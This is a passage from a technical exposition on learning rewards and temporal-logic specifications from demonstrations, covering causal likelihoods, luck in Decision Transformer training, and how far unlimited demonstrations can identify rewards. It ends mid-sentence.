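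The non-causal model weights each trajectory by its transition probability, multiplied by exp(5) if the trajectory reaches the goal. The weights add up to exp(5) + 1, or 149.4, so the failed attempt, which has a weight of 0.1, has a probability of 0.1 / 149.4 = 0.00067. This is about 1/75 of its probability under random choice. The table gives each trajectory's likelihood under "reach the goal" divided by its probability under random choice.

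| Trajectory | Probability under random choice | Ratio, causal model | Ratio, non-causal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, reaches the goal | 0.45 | 1.96 | 1.99 |
| A, misses | 0.05 | 1.96 | 0.013 |
| B, reaches the goal | 0.05 | 0.036 | 1.99 |
| B, misses | 0.45 | 0.036 | 0.013 |

The causal ratio depends only on the action, while the non-causal ratio depends only on the outcome. The non-causal model predicts that the agent reaches the goal 99.3% of the time, although no policy can exceed 90%. Its prediction is too high because it changes the odds of success, predicting that 94% of the trajectories that begin with B succeed.

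Part of the factor of 75 comes from using the same coefficient in both models. If the learner instead fits the non-causal model to the causal policy's 88.6% success rate, the failed attempt is only 4.4 times less likely than under random choice, but it is still evidence against the goal.

When there are several steps, the demonstrator's response to bad luck is also evidence. If the demonstrator gets a second attempt after a miss, a mistake on the first attempt matters less, and the recursion gives A a probability of only 0.72 on the first attempt and 0.98, as before, on the second. Picking A, missing and picking A again is therefore 2.8 times as likely under "reach the goal" as under random choice, whatever the outcome of the second attempt. Most of that evidence comes from the second choice.

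In practice the learner has to estimate k. The policy's success rate rises with k, so a binary search can find the value that matches the observed rate. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) uses the same policy and search, and judges each candidate task by how surprising the demonstrations would be under it. Sometimes no value of k fits. If the demonstrator in the example reached the goal in 19 of 20 attempts, it did better than any policy can on average, and the learner would have to attribute the excess to luck. Ziebart and colleagues likewise assume that the observed statistics are achievable.

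### Six demonstrations on a slippery grid

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia tested the causal model on an 8-by-8 grid of coloured tiles. The agent could try to move in four directions, but with probability 1/32 it slipped and moved left. It had ten steps to recharge while avoiding lava and obeying the drying rule. The learner received six demonstrations with no labels showing which had succeeded. One had failed because the agent kept slipping left and could not dry off in time.

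They compared eight candidates: the three parts of the task, every combination of them, and a specification that every trajectory satisfies, which corresponds to random behaviour. For each candidate, they chose k so that the policy satisfied it as often as the demonstrations did. The table gives the natural logarithm of each candidate's likelihood relative to random behaviour.

| Candidate specification | Relative log likelihood |
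|---|---|
| Avoid lava, recharge, and don't recharge while wet (the true task) | 27 |
| Recharge, and don't recharge while wet | 15 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| Any behaviour (random actions) | 0 |
| Avoid lava, and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava | −22 |

The true task ranked first despite the failure. Its lead of 12 means the demonstrations were about 160,000 times as likely under the true task as under the runner-up. That is strong evidence within the model, but the test, like the 2018 experiment, used one grid and a list of candidates that included the true task.

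"Avoid lava" scores far below random behaviour, even though it is part of the true task, because the causal likelihood also takes into account how the agent behaved while it satisfied the rule. An agent that only wanted to avoid lava would have no reason to go near it. The score in the previous section could not fall below that of random behaviour, because it is a KL divergence and so never negative.

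This effect can be large. Suppose each demonstration contains one choice between a step beside lava, with a 1/32 chance of slipping in, and a safe step. An agent that avoids lava 99.9% of the time can take the risky step only 3.2% of the time, while a random agent takes it half the time. Each risky step is then about 16 times less likely under "avoid lava" than under random behaviour, and six of them give a relative log likelihood of about −16. If the risky step leads to the charger, an agent that also wants to recharge has a good reason to take it. This is a plausible explanation for the −22, though Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia do not analyse it this way.

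A learner therefore cannot score the parts of a task separately and add up the results. Here the three parts score −22, 5 and −10, which sum to −27, while the whole task scores +27. A learner that kept only the parts that beat random behaviour would discard two of the three.

A long list of candidates is now harder to search because the likelihood depends on every action, so the learner can no longer skip broader specifications as the 2018 search did. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia leave open how to choose which candidates to evaluate and what prior to give them.

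Calculating the score of one candidate is feasible, although the policy depends on history. With four actions and two possible results per step, ten steps produce up to about a billion branches, but most are redundant. Once the robot has touched lava, for example, nothing it does later can make the trajectory satisfy the true task. The program merges branches with identical futures and skips decisions that no longer matter. It still adds ln n to the value for each skipped choice among n actions, so the result is unchanged. The compressed diagram for the true task had 577 nodes, and the program built it in 1.6 seconds. The diagram's size grows at most linearly with the number of steps if a small automaton can track the specification.

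### A single failed demonstration

In another test, the learner received only one demonstration, the robot's failed path in the wind. One failure gives an observed success rate of zero, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia fixed the rate at 0.9. Under the causal model, the path was more than three times as likely given the true task, "reach yellow while avoiding red", as given either half alone or random behaviour.

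The non-causal model ranked the true task last and placed all three specifications below random behaviour. The true task trailed "reach yellow" by only 0.01 in log likelihood, but the order follows from how the model scores failed trajectories. For a fixed success rate p, the non-causal ratio for a failed trajectory, (1 − p)/(1 − q), falls as the chance satisfaction rate q falls. Combining two requirements cannot raise q, so when a trajectory breaks both the full task and one of its parts, the full task cannot score higher than that part.

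The causal model explains failures that happened, but a faulty sensor can also record a failure that didn't, which calls for a different method. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, treat each recorded trajectory as an approximation. Their method lists the trajectories that differ from the record in a few places, and looks for the shortest temporal-logic formula consistent with at least one trajectory in each list. If the panel's recorder could misread one press, the record green, white, white would be compatible with "green, later blue", because the last press might have been blue. Fahim and colleagues report that when records are uncertain, their formulas are closer to the true ones than those learned by existing methods.

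### Learning from lucky successes

The opposite mistake is to treat a lucky success as a sign of a good choice. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) examines this mistake in methods that train an agent on recorded trajectories, the best known of which is Decision Transformer. These methods learn to predict the next action from the current state and the total reward received over the rest of the trajectory. After training, an operator specifies a high total, and the agent takes the actions the model predicts.

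Although these methods do not infer an aim, they similarly assume that trajectories with a given result show how to achieve it. If a random demonstrator chooses between A and B, 10% of its successes come from B. An agent that copies the successes will choose B 10% of the time and reach the goal 82% of the time, whereas always choosing A would reach it 90% of the time. The non-causal model predicts the same action probabilities if the learner assumes that the demonstrator always succeeds.

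Paster and colleagues give an example in which the loss is larger. An agent has three actions, and a random policy collects the data. One action always pays 1. One of the two gambles also pays 1 half the time, but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. Among the trajectories that earned exactly 1, a third used this gamble. An agent that copies them earns

1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1 ≈ −0.17

instead of 1. More data does not help, because the losing gambles never enter the selection.

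They prove that, with unlimited data, asking for a result works under one condition. Knowing that a trajectory achieved the result must reveal nothing about the environment's random transitions beyond what the earlier states and actions reveal. Total reward usually fails this condition, since a high total suggests good luck.

Their method, ESPER, groups trajectories so that the group label does not help predict the next state. In the gambling example, each group could contain trajectories that used the same action. ESPER then replaces each trajectory's total reward with its group's average, which includes the losses.

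In the gambling test, the best average reward was −0.02 for Decision Transformer and 1.0 for ESPER. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where the reward was 1 for building a 128 tile, Decision Transformer scored 0.57 and ESPER 0.81. Conservative Q-Learning, which estimates the expected value of each action, scored 1.0 in the gambling test and 0.70 in 2048. Increasing the 2048 data from 5% to all 5 million frames did not improve Decision Transformer. The Connect Four results are harder to interpret because the paper reports Decision Transformer's best average reward as 0.8 in one place and as no more than 0.2 in another. ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its results can vary with the training settings and with how the grouping turns out.

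A learner that infers aims can avoid this mistake by using the causal likelihood. In the table for the single decision, reaching the goal with B is about 28 times less likely under "reach the goal" than under random choice. However, this protection fails if someone has removed the failures from the data without telling the learner. Suppose a random demonstrator chooses between A and B many times, and the learner sees only 20 successes, typically 18 from A and 2 from B. With k = 5, the causal likelihood then favours "reach the goal" over random choice by about 245 to 1, although the demonstrator had no aim. To correct this, the learner must include the selection in its likelihood. Random choice then predicts A's 90% share of the successes.

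### Specifications that state probabilities

In a random environment, the task itself may be specified in terms of probabilities. For example, an office robot might have to deliver coffee with probability at least 0.9. A single trajectory neither satisfies nor violates this requirement, because chance can make a good policy fail or a poor one succeed.

Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, therefore learn from complete models of behaviour. Each example is a Markov chain that gives the probability of every next state when a fixed policy acts in a known environment. Each chain is labelled desirable or undesirable, and the program searches for a short formula that separates the two groups.

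The program starts with the shortest temporal-logic formulas and calculates the probability that each chain satisfies a given formula. It accepts the formula if the lowest probability among the desirable chains exceeds the highest probability among the undesirable ones by more than a set margin, which was 0.05 in the experiments. It then places the threshold halfway between those two probabilities. If no single formula is enough, the program combines several.

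In one experiment, agents crossed a frozen lake on which they often slid sideways. Ten desirable policies were trained to reach a campsite without falling into holes, and ten undesirable ones were trained only to reach it. The program returned "avoid holes with probability greater than 0.76" in under two seconds. This describes the difference between the groups and leaves out the campsite, which both were trained to reach.

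The same limitation appeared when the task was to visit campsite a and later campsite b, and the undesirable policies were less reliable attempts at that task. From ten chains, the program learned only that the agent should probably reach b. From larger samples, it learned that the agent should probably reach both campsites, but never that it should reach a first. A formula can therefore separate good policies from bad ones without fully describing the intended task.

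The search is exhaustive within its limits, so a failure to find a formula is also informative. Roy and colleagues compared two versions of a protocol in which two parties exchange secrets bit by bit. With up to five secrets, the program found a difference in the probability that one party learns the other's secrets first. With six or seven, it found nothing, so no single formula within the chosen limits on size and nesting separates the two versions by more than 0.05.

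The method needs the transition probabilities of every chain. A learner with only demonstrations has to estimate them, which takes a lot of data. Suppose one policy satisfies a rule 90% of the time and another satisfies it 85% of the time. To distinguish them, a learner that only counts successes needs roughly 350 demonstrations of each for the gap in their success rates to be twice its standard error.

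## Which rewards remain possible after unlimited demonstrations

With unlimited demonstrations, a learner can find the demonstrator's policy exactly by counting. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that if the demonstrator keeps returning to a state, the share of visits on which it takes an action approaches the policy's probability for that action. Counting also gives the transition probabilities. Even then, infinitely many rewards produce the same policy. How much these rewards differ depends on how the demonstrator chooses actions, and whether the differences matter depends on how the learner will use the reward.

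### When the demonstrator is optimal

A reward of zero for every step makes every policy optimal, so it fits any optimal demonstrator. As Cao and colleagues recount, Ng and Russell worked out in 2000 which rewards make a given deterministic policy optimal when the reward depends only on the state. They then used linear programming to select the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. This rules out the zero reward, but only by convention, since the demonstrations fit the rejected rewards equally well.

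Excluding the zero reward still leaves very different candidates. Suppose an agent chooses at each step whether to be in state 1 or state 2 next, and the choice always succeeds. The discount factor is 0.9, and the demonstrator always chooses state 2. One reward that fits gives 0 for every step into state 2 and −0.01 for every step into state 1. Another gives 0 and −1,000. Both make always choosing state 2 optimal, although the first describes a slight preference for state 2 and the second an extreme aversion to state 1.

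Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe the complete set of rewards that fit. The learner may pick any number Ψ(s) as the value of each state s. A reward then fits if, for every state and action,

average of [reward + γ × Ψ(next state)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for the optimal actions and only for those. Here γ is the discount factor. Once the learner has picked the values, the average reward of each optimal action is fixed, while the reward of every other action only has to stay below a ceiling.

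This result assumes that the demonstrator takes every optimal action some of the time. If it always breaks ties the same way, the learner cannot tell whether an action it never takes is just as good. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that the observed policy then does not even determine which policies are optimal. An optimal demonstrator also does not show what it would do in states it never visits. If the agent starts in state 2 and stays there, the rewards for steps out of state 1 can be almost anything, as long as they do not make it worthwhile to visit state 1.

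### Potential shaping

Potential shaping changes the reward without changing the preferred behaviour. It attaches a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and adds

γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward of each step. In the two-state example, let the potentials be 0 for state 1 and 10 for state 2.

| Step | Added reward |
|---|---|
| Stay in state 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Move from 1 to 2 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = +9 |
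| Stay in state 2 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 |
| Move from 2 to 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 |

If an agent starts in state 1, moves to state 2 and stays there, it gains 9 from the move and loses 1 at every later step. The discounted losses, 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, add up to 9 and cancel the gain, so the agent's total does not change. The total also does not change for an agent that stays in state 1 forever. An agent that starts in state 2 loses 10 whatever it does.

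The same cancellation happens with any potentials. Each step adds the discounted potential of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts it again. Over an endless trajectory, only the starting state's potential remains, with a minus sign. The agent cannot choose where it starts, so every course of action gains or loses the same amount.

If the true reward is zero everywhere, the shaped reward consists of the four numbers in the table. An agent with this reward and a discount factor of 0.9 has no preference between any two courses of action, even though the numbers make it look as if the agent strongly wants to reach state 2 and stay there. Reading a learned reward step by step to find what the demonstrator likes can therefore be badly misleading.

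According to Cao and colleagues, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. If the environment is fixed and the demonstrator is optimal, many other changes to the reward also preserve the optimal policies, such as replacing the −0.01 above with −1,000.

### What random choices add

Cao and colleagues ask what remains undetermined when the demonstrator chooses at random in a known way. Their demonstrator is entropy-regularised, which means that it seeks a high total of reward plus a bonus for unpredictable choices. This leads to the same soft Bellman recursion as maximum causal entropy. With k for the rationality coefficient, the probability of an action is

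π(a | s) = exp(k × [Q(s, a) − V(s)]),

where V(s) is the value of the state and Q(s, a) is the reward of the action plus the discounted average value of the next state. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

r(s, a) = (1/k) × ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summing over next states s′.

The learner knows everything on the right-hand side except V, and Cao and colleagues prove that the policy provides no information about V. For any choice of values, the formula gives exactly one reward, and an agent with that reward has those values and the observed policy. When this reward is substituted into the recursion, the chosen values satisfy it because the action probabilities sum to 1. With a discount factor below 1, the recursion has only one solution, so the chosen values are the agent's values.

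Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and m actions, a reward has n × m numbers. The policy has only n × (m − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves n free numbers in the reward, one for each state.

Suppose the demonstrator in the two-state example chooses state 2 with probability 0.8 from either state, and k is 1. The table lists four of the infinitely many rewards that produce this behaviour.

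| | Log-probability alone | With potentials 0 and 10 | Reward depends only on the current state | Staying earns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in state 1 | −1.61 | −1.61 | 0 | 0 |
| Move from 1 to 2 | −0.22 | 8.78 | 0 | 13.86 |
| Stay in state 2 | −0.22 | −1.22 | 1.54 | 0 |
| Move from 2 to 1 | −1.61 | −11.61 | 1.54 | −13.86 |
| Value of state 1 | 0 | 0 | 16.09 | 16.09 |
| Value of state 2 | 0 | −10 | 17.63 | 2.23 |

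The first reward is the logarithm of each action's probability. Both states then have the same value, so the agent would behave the same way if it cared only about the current step. Under the third reward, the agent goes to state 2 because being there gives 1.54 more reward per step. Under the fourth, the reward depends only on the move, and being in state 2 adds nothing. Cao and colleagues describe the basic challenge of inverse reinforcement learning as separating the reward an agent gets now from the reward it expects later.

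The formula requires every action to have positive probability, because the logarithm of zero is not finite. An entropy-regularised demonstrator with finite rewards always meets this condition. A deterministic demonstrator does not, and its choices reveal which action it prefers but not how strongly. If the demonstrator chooses state 2 with probability 0.8, then Q must be higher for state 2 than for state 1 by exactly ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If it chooses state 2 every time because it is optimal, the learner knows only that the difference is positive.

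The learner has this advantage only if it knows how the demonstrator randomises. Doubling k and halving all rewards gives the same policy, so if k is unknown, the scale of the reward is also undetermined. If the demonstrator doesn't err in the way the formula assumes, the calculated strengths can be wrong.

### When the remaining ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and colleagues compare optimal behaviour with two models of random behaviour that value actions slightly differently. The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator ranks actions as if it would behave optimally from the next step on, whereas the maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator allows for its own later mistakes. The same reward usually produces different action probabilities under the two models, but both leave the same ambiguity about the reward, which consists of potential shaping and a change that Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution.

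S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. It is possible when the reward for a step can depend on the state the step leads to. In the earlier single-decision example, action A reached a goal with probability 0.9 and action B with probability 0.1. One reward gives 1 for reaching the goal. Another gives 9 if A misses, 1/9 if B misses, and 0 for reaching the goal. A earns 0.9 on average and B earns 0.1 under both rewards, so a demonstrator behaves exactly the same whether it is rewarded only for reaching the goal or only for missing it.

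Unlimited demonstrations from a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator still fit more than one reward. Skalse and Abate show that all of these rewards rank policies in the same order, as long as the environment and discount factor stay the same. The learner can therefore optimise any of them and get a policy that is also best under the true reward.

Optimal demonstrations guarantee less, because they determine which policies are best but not how the others rank, except in trivial cases such as a single state with two actions. If a commuter can take the motorway, the side streets or the bus, and always takes the motorway, we can't tell which of the other two they prefer. The full ranking matters in practice because, as Skalse and colleagues point out, people often use reinforcement learning algorithms that are not guaranteed to find the best policy. Such an algorithm may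 return a suboptimal policy, so the reward needs to rank those policies correctly too.

All these guarantees fail when the environment changes, because two rewards that were indistinguishable in the old environment can lead to different actions in the new one. Suppose an engineer slightly improves action A so that it reaches the goal 99% of the time. An agent that gets 1 for reaching the goal still prefers A, which now earns 0.99 on average. An agent with the reward for misses switches to B, because A now earns 0.09 on average and B earns 0.1.

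A learner can rule out S′-redistribution by assuming that the reward depends only on the state and the action, but the learned reward can still be unsafe to use in an environment with different transition probabilities. In the formula of Cao and colleagues, the undetermined part of the reward contains an average over next states, calculated with the original probabilities. In the new environment, that part is generally no longer potential shaping and can change the agent's preferences.

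A learned reward can also give the wrong best policy when the discount factor changes. In the earlier example, the agent's true reward is zero and the learner has the shaped reward of 0, +9, −1 and −10. With a discount factor of g, going to state 2 next is worth 9 − 10g more than going to state 1. At 0.9 the difference is zero, so every policy is optimal, as under the true reward. At 0.89 the best policy is always to choose state 2, and at 0.91 it is always to choose state 1.

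In this example the true reward is zero, so even a small added reward determines which action is best. But the potentials can be arbitrarily large, so a small change in the discount factor does not guarantee a small error. With potentials of 0 and 10 million, changing the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.89 makes going to state 2 worth 100,000 more, which would outweigh any ordinary reward.

Skalse and Abate prove that the problem is general. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 exactly when the rewards rank all policies in the same order, and a small distance guarantees that optimising one reward loses little value under the other. If the transition probabilities change, even slightly and in only one state, the largest distance within every group of previously indistinguishable rewards becomes 1. Any change in the discount factor has the same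 result, as long as the agent's actions have some effect on the next state.

These theorems describe the worst candidate rewards rather than typical ones. A learning algorithm returns one reward from the group, and if it favours small rewards, it will not return one with potentials in the millions. But the theorems do show that the demonstrations cannot justify confidence in how the reward will perform elsewhere, so any such confidence has to come from a preference like this.

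### A second discount factor or a second environment

If two rewards lead to different behaviour at a new discount factor, we can tell them apart by watching a demonstrator with that discount factor. The table gave four rewards under which an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 chooses state 2 with probability 0.8. At a discount factor of 0.5, the probabilities are 0.80, 0.995, 0.68 and 0.999, in the order of the columns.

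Cao and colleagues state when a learner can determine any reward, up to a constant added to every step, by observing two entropy-regularised agents that have the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities. The two settings must be "value-distinguishing", which means that adding a constant to every step is the only change of reward that counts as potential shaping in both.

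The two-state example meets this condition for discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. The change of 0, +9, −1 and −10 is potential shaping at 0.9 but not at 0.5. At 0.5, state 1 would need a potential of 0, because staying there adds nothing, and state 2 would need a potential of 2, because staying there adds −1. The move from 1 to 2 would then add 0.5 × 2 = 1 instead of 9.

A second discount factor does not help if the agent's actions have no effect on the next state. Someone who chooses lunch every day from a menu that changes regardless of their choice reveals which dishes they prefer on each menu, but not how much they like one menu compared with another. To learn that, the learner needs an environment in which actions affect the next state.

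Even when the condition holds, the two settings may be too similar to be useful. Cao and colleagues note that small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward if the equations are nearly redundant. For example, suppose the learner must distinguish the zero reward from the shaped one. An agent with the zero reward chooses state 2 with probability 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.5, an agent with the shaped reward chooses it with probability 0.98, so a handful of choices is enough to tell the two apart. At a discount factor of 0.89, that probability is 0.525, and the learner needs about 1,600 choices before the gap is twice its standard error.

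Cao and colleagues tested the effect of observing a second agent with a different discount factor, using a simulation with ten states, five actions and randomly generated rewards. They first gave a program the exact policy of an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 and started its search from six different random guesses. The program reproduced the policy almost perfectly, but the rewards it learned did not match the true reward. When it also received the policy of an agent with a discount factor of 0.25, it consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant. The remaining errors were about a tenth as large as before and came from the numerical search.

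In some control problems, observing policies under two different discount factors is always enough to determine the reward up to a constant. Kalman asked in 1964 whether an observer could recover a quadratic cost from optimal control. Cao and colleagues study a one-dimensional version where the state is a single number, actions shift it in proportion to their size, and the reward is quadratic. One agent's policy leaves two coefficients of the reward undetermined, besides the constant. Observing a second agent with the same environment and reward but a different discount factor determines both coefficients.

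Observing more experts can narrow the set of possible rewards only if they differ in more than how careful they are. If they have the same reward, discount factor and environment, potential shaping leaves each of their policies unchanged, so a hundred experts leave the same ambiguity as one.

The hardest condition to meet in practice is that the demonstrators share a reward, since two people who differ in patience probably also differ in what they want. The learner also has to know both discount factors. If the equations have no solution, at least one of the assumptions is false. This check is useful because two policies chosen independently usually have no reward in common, but the assumptions may be false even when a solution exists.

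### Deadlines

A known deadline can take the place of a second discount factor, because an agent near the end of a task has less future to consider than one at the start. Suppose the agent in the two-state example starts in state 1, makes only two choices, and earns nothing afterwards. With the zero reward, it chooses at random both times. With the shaped reward, it chooses at random the first time, because the 9 it would gain by moving exactly offsets being in a worse position for the second choice. If it is still in state 1 for the second choice, it moves to state 2 with probability 0.9999, because no losses can follow.

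Kim and colleagues (2021) used this idea to determine rewards in deterministic environments. Cao and colleagues extended their result to random environments and to any known final reward. The extended result requires that the reward of a step not depend on time, and that there be some time at which the agent could be in any state. The agent's possible action sequences must also differ enough in how long they keep it in each state.

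In a deterministic environment, these conditions hold if the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within d steps. A deadline of d + 1 steps is then long enough, which is two steps in the example above. If the agent cannot stay put, two loops through the starting state also work if their lengths have no common factor. In a three-state example from Cao and colleagues, A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B. The loops have lengths 2 and 3, and a deadline of seven steps is enough.

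The method fails if the environment forces the agent through groups of states in a fixed rotation. If steps alternate between day and night, for example, adding the same amount to the reward of every daytime step does not change the agent's behavior, since day comes whatever the agent does. The learner also needs many separate trajectories, because it must estimate a different policy for every time step.

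### Assumptions about the reward

When the learner can observe only one policy, it can still rule out rewards by making assumptions, commonly that the reward depends only on the current state. In the two-state example, this assumption leaves only the reward in the third column of the table, up to a constant.

Cao and colleagues show when a policy determines a state-only reward up to a constant. They call two states linked if a single state can lead to both, or if both are linked to a third state. In a deterministic environment, the policy determines the reward up to a constant if and only if all states are linked. The same holds in a random environment if the agent has enough independent actions in each state to match the number of possible next states.

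The policy can also contradict the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. In the two-state example, a state-only reward makes state 2 equally attractive from either state, so the agent must choose it with the same probability in both. If the demonstrator chose state 2 with probability 0.8 from state 1 and 0.6 from state 2, no state-only reward would fit. A learner could then conclude that the reward also depends on the action, or that the behavioural model is wrong.

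Econometricians often fix the reward of one action instead. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, calls this the anchor-action assumption and attributes the classical result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). If the learner knows the reward of one action in every state, as well as the discount factor and the distribution of the random part of the choices, it can calculate all the other rewards. The formula of Cao and colleagues shows why. With a known reward for the anchor action a₀, it becomes

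V(s) = r(s, a₀) − (1/k) × ln π(a₀ | s) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a₀) V(s′).

This gives one equation for each unknown value, and the equations have exactly one solution when the discount factor is below 1. If staying put earns zero reward in the two-state example, the values are 16.09 and 2.23, which produce the fourth column of the table.

The result also applies to inverse reinforcement learning because the standard models of the two traditions produce the same distribution of trajectories, as Kang proves.

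The inferred reward depends heavily on the anchor. If staying put earns nothing, the demonstrator receives 13.86 for moving to state 2. If the reward depends only on the state, the demonstrator receives 1.54 for each step in state 2. The demonstrations fit both rewards perfectly, so the learner needs a reason from outside the demonstrations to prefer one. The demonstrator could provide one by saying that it gets nothing from waiting, if the learner can trust that statement.

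### Asking for comparisons

Another outside source is a person who sees two fragments of a trajectory and picks the better one. Skalse and colleagues consider a person whose errors follow the Boltzmann formula. With unlimited comparisons between fragments of every length, the learner can determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. In the two-state example, a person with the shaped reward would usually prefer a single step from 1 to 2 over a single step staying in 1, while a person with zero reward would pick each equally often.

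As in demonstrations, errors are informative because a person who never made a mistake would show which fragment is better, but not by how much. The method also requires the person to judge a fragment only by the reward it contains, not by where it leads. If someone liked the step to state 2 because of what comes afterwards, their judgment would again mix present and future reward.

Comparisons of whole trajectories from the start are less informative because they cannot detect potential shaping if all starting states have the same potential. In that case, shaping changes every trajectory's return by the same amount. Skalse and colleagues show more generally that combining two data sources reduces ambiguity if each rules out some rewards that the other leaves possible. They caution that most sources leave similar kinds of ambiguity within a single environment, which is another reason to collect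 data in several environments.

### Continuous spaces and other kinds of discounting

Most of the theorems above assume finite lists of states and actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identifiability results to much more general spaces, including continuous ones such as a robot's position and speed. It also shows how quickly a learner approaches the limit of unlimited data when the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the task has a fixed length. The squared error in the weights provably shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so doubling the data roughly halves it.

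Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure error in the weights by how strongly a change in them affects the fit to the demonstrations. A change that leaves the demonstrator's policy the same does not affect the fit, so it does not count as an error. Their result shows that the learner quickly finds what the demonstrations can determine. Whatever the demonstrations cannot determine stays as uncertain as before, so the weights need not converge on the demonstrator's own.

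People may be harder to learn from than these theorems suggest, because the theorems for endless tasks assume a fixed discount factor (exponential discounting). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) cites extensive behavioural research suggesting that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + ct), where c is a constant.

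Hyperbolic discounting can make an agent abandon its plan. In an example from Skalse and Abate, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits one step later has a reward of 30. With c = 1, the plan to buy a membership and exercise is initially worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent buys the membership. Exercising is then worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent goes home instead. An observer who assumes exponential discounting and optimal choices might explain this behavior by concluding that the agent enjoys buying memberships.

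An agent that discounts non-exponentially disagrees with its later self, so its best policy can be defined in more than one way. Skalse and Abate therefore construct three behavioural models for agents with general discounting. They show that, for any non-exponential discounting, demonstrations from these agents generally do not determine the reward well enough to identify the correct optimal policy, even if the learner knows exactly how the demonstrator discounts.

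## Which specifications remain possible after unlimited demonstrations

Potential shaping cannot alter a specification, because a specification has no per-step rewards to change. Unlimited demonstrations can still fail to determine the specification, because different specifications can produce the same behaviour. In the simplest case, two specifications describe the same set of trajectories. On the panel of four buttons, "never red" and "every press is green, blue or white" allow the same 27 sequences, so it makes no difference which one the learner returns.

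Two specifications may also differ only on trajectories that are impossible in the environment. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) calls two formulas equivalent relative to an environment if no feasible trajectory satisfies one and violates the other. One of its examples is Taxi, a standard test problem in which a cab picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. In Taxi, "eventually deliver" and "pick up, and later deliver" are equivalent because the cab cannot deliver a passenger it has not picked up.

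Removing the red button from the panel has the same effect. The three remaining buttons give 27 possible sequences of three presses, all of which satisfy "never red".

| Specification | Chance satisfaction rate with the red button | Chance satisfaction rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Never red | 27/64 = 0.42 | 27/27 = 1 |
| Green at least once | 37/64 = 0.58 | 19/27 = 0.70 |
| Green at least once, and never red | 19/64 = 0.30 | 19/27 = 0.70 |
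| Green, later blue | 10/64 = 0.16 | 7/27 = 0.26 |

Without the red button, demonstrators and random pressing both satisfy "never red" with probability 1, so every demonstration is equally likely under "never red" and under random pressing. After a million demonstrations, the odds between the two are still the prior odds. Adding "never red" to another rule doesn't change the likelihoods either. "Green at least once" allows the same 19 sequences with or without "never red", and a demonstrator who always succeeds produces each with probability 1/19 in both cases.

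Finally, two specifications may differ only in places the demonstrator rarely visits. Suppose a robot has to reach a charger, and the only lava is in a far corner of the grid. If reaching the charger is its only task, it strays into that corner in one trajectory out of 1,000, but if it must also avoid lava, it never does. Each demonstration that stays out of the corner is then 1/0.999 times as probable under the second specification as under the first, so the learner needs about 3,000 of them to multiply the odds in favor of the second by 20. Unlimited demonstrations would distinguish the two, though a real learner may never have enough. If the robot always takes the shortest route, it never enters the corner under either specification, and even unlimited demonstrations don't help.

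### Searching without a list of candidates

The experiments with 930 and eight candidates started from a list. There is no complete list of automata, because an automaton can have any number of internal states. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* therefore constructs candidates as it goes. It looks for an automaton with a low value of

energy = description length + surprise,

where the surprise is minus the logarithm of the demonstrations' likelihood under the maximum-causal-entropy policy. Low energy corresponds to high posterior probability under a prior that falls exponentially with description length.

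The test environment is an 8-by-8 grid of coloured tiles where wind pushes the robot down with probability 1/32. In one demonstration, the robot tries to move left, slips into water, visits a drying tile and then heads for a charger. The program keeps a list of trajectories that it has provisionally labelled as successes or failures. The list starts empty, and each round has four steps:

1. Find the 20 smallest automata that agree with every label on the list, and pick one at random, favouring short descriptions.
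2. Calculate how a demonstrator with that task would behave, and how surprising the real demonstrations would be.
3. Choose a point where the demonstrator could have done something else, preferably one where a change in the value of the alternatives would make the demonstrations much less surprising. Then generate a trajectory that leaves the demonstration at that point.
4. Give this trajectory the opposite label to the one the automaton gives it, and add it to the list.

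Suppose the first automaton is "recharge and avoid lava". A robot with that task has no reason to dry off, so after slipping into the water it might head for the drying tile with probability 0.1 and do something else with probability 0.9. Let Q be the value of the action the robot took, and V the combined value of the alternatives. The surprise of the action is

−ln [exp(Q) / (exp(Q) + exp(V))] = −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3,

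and its derivative with respect to V is

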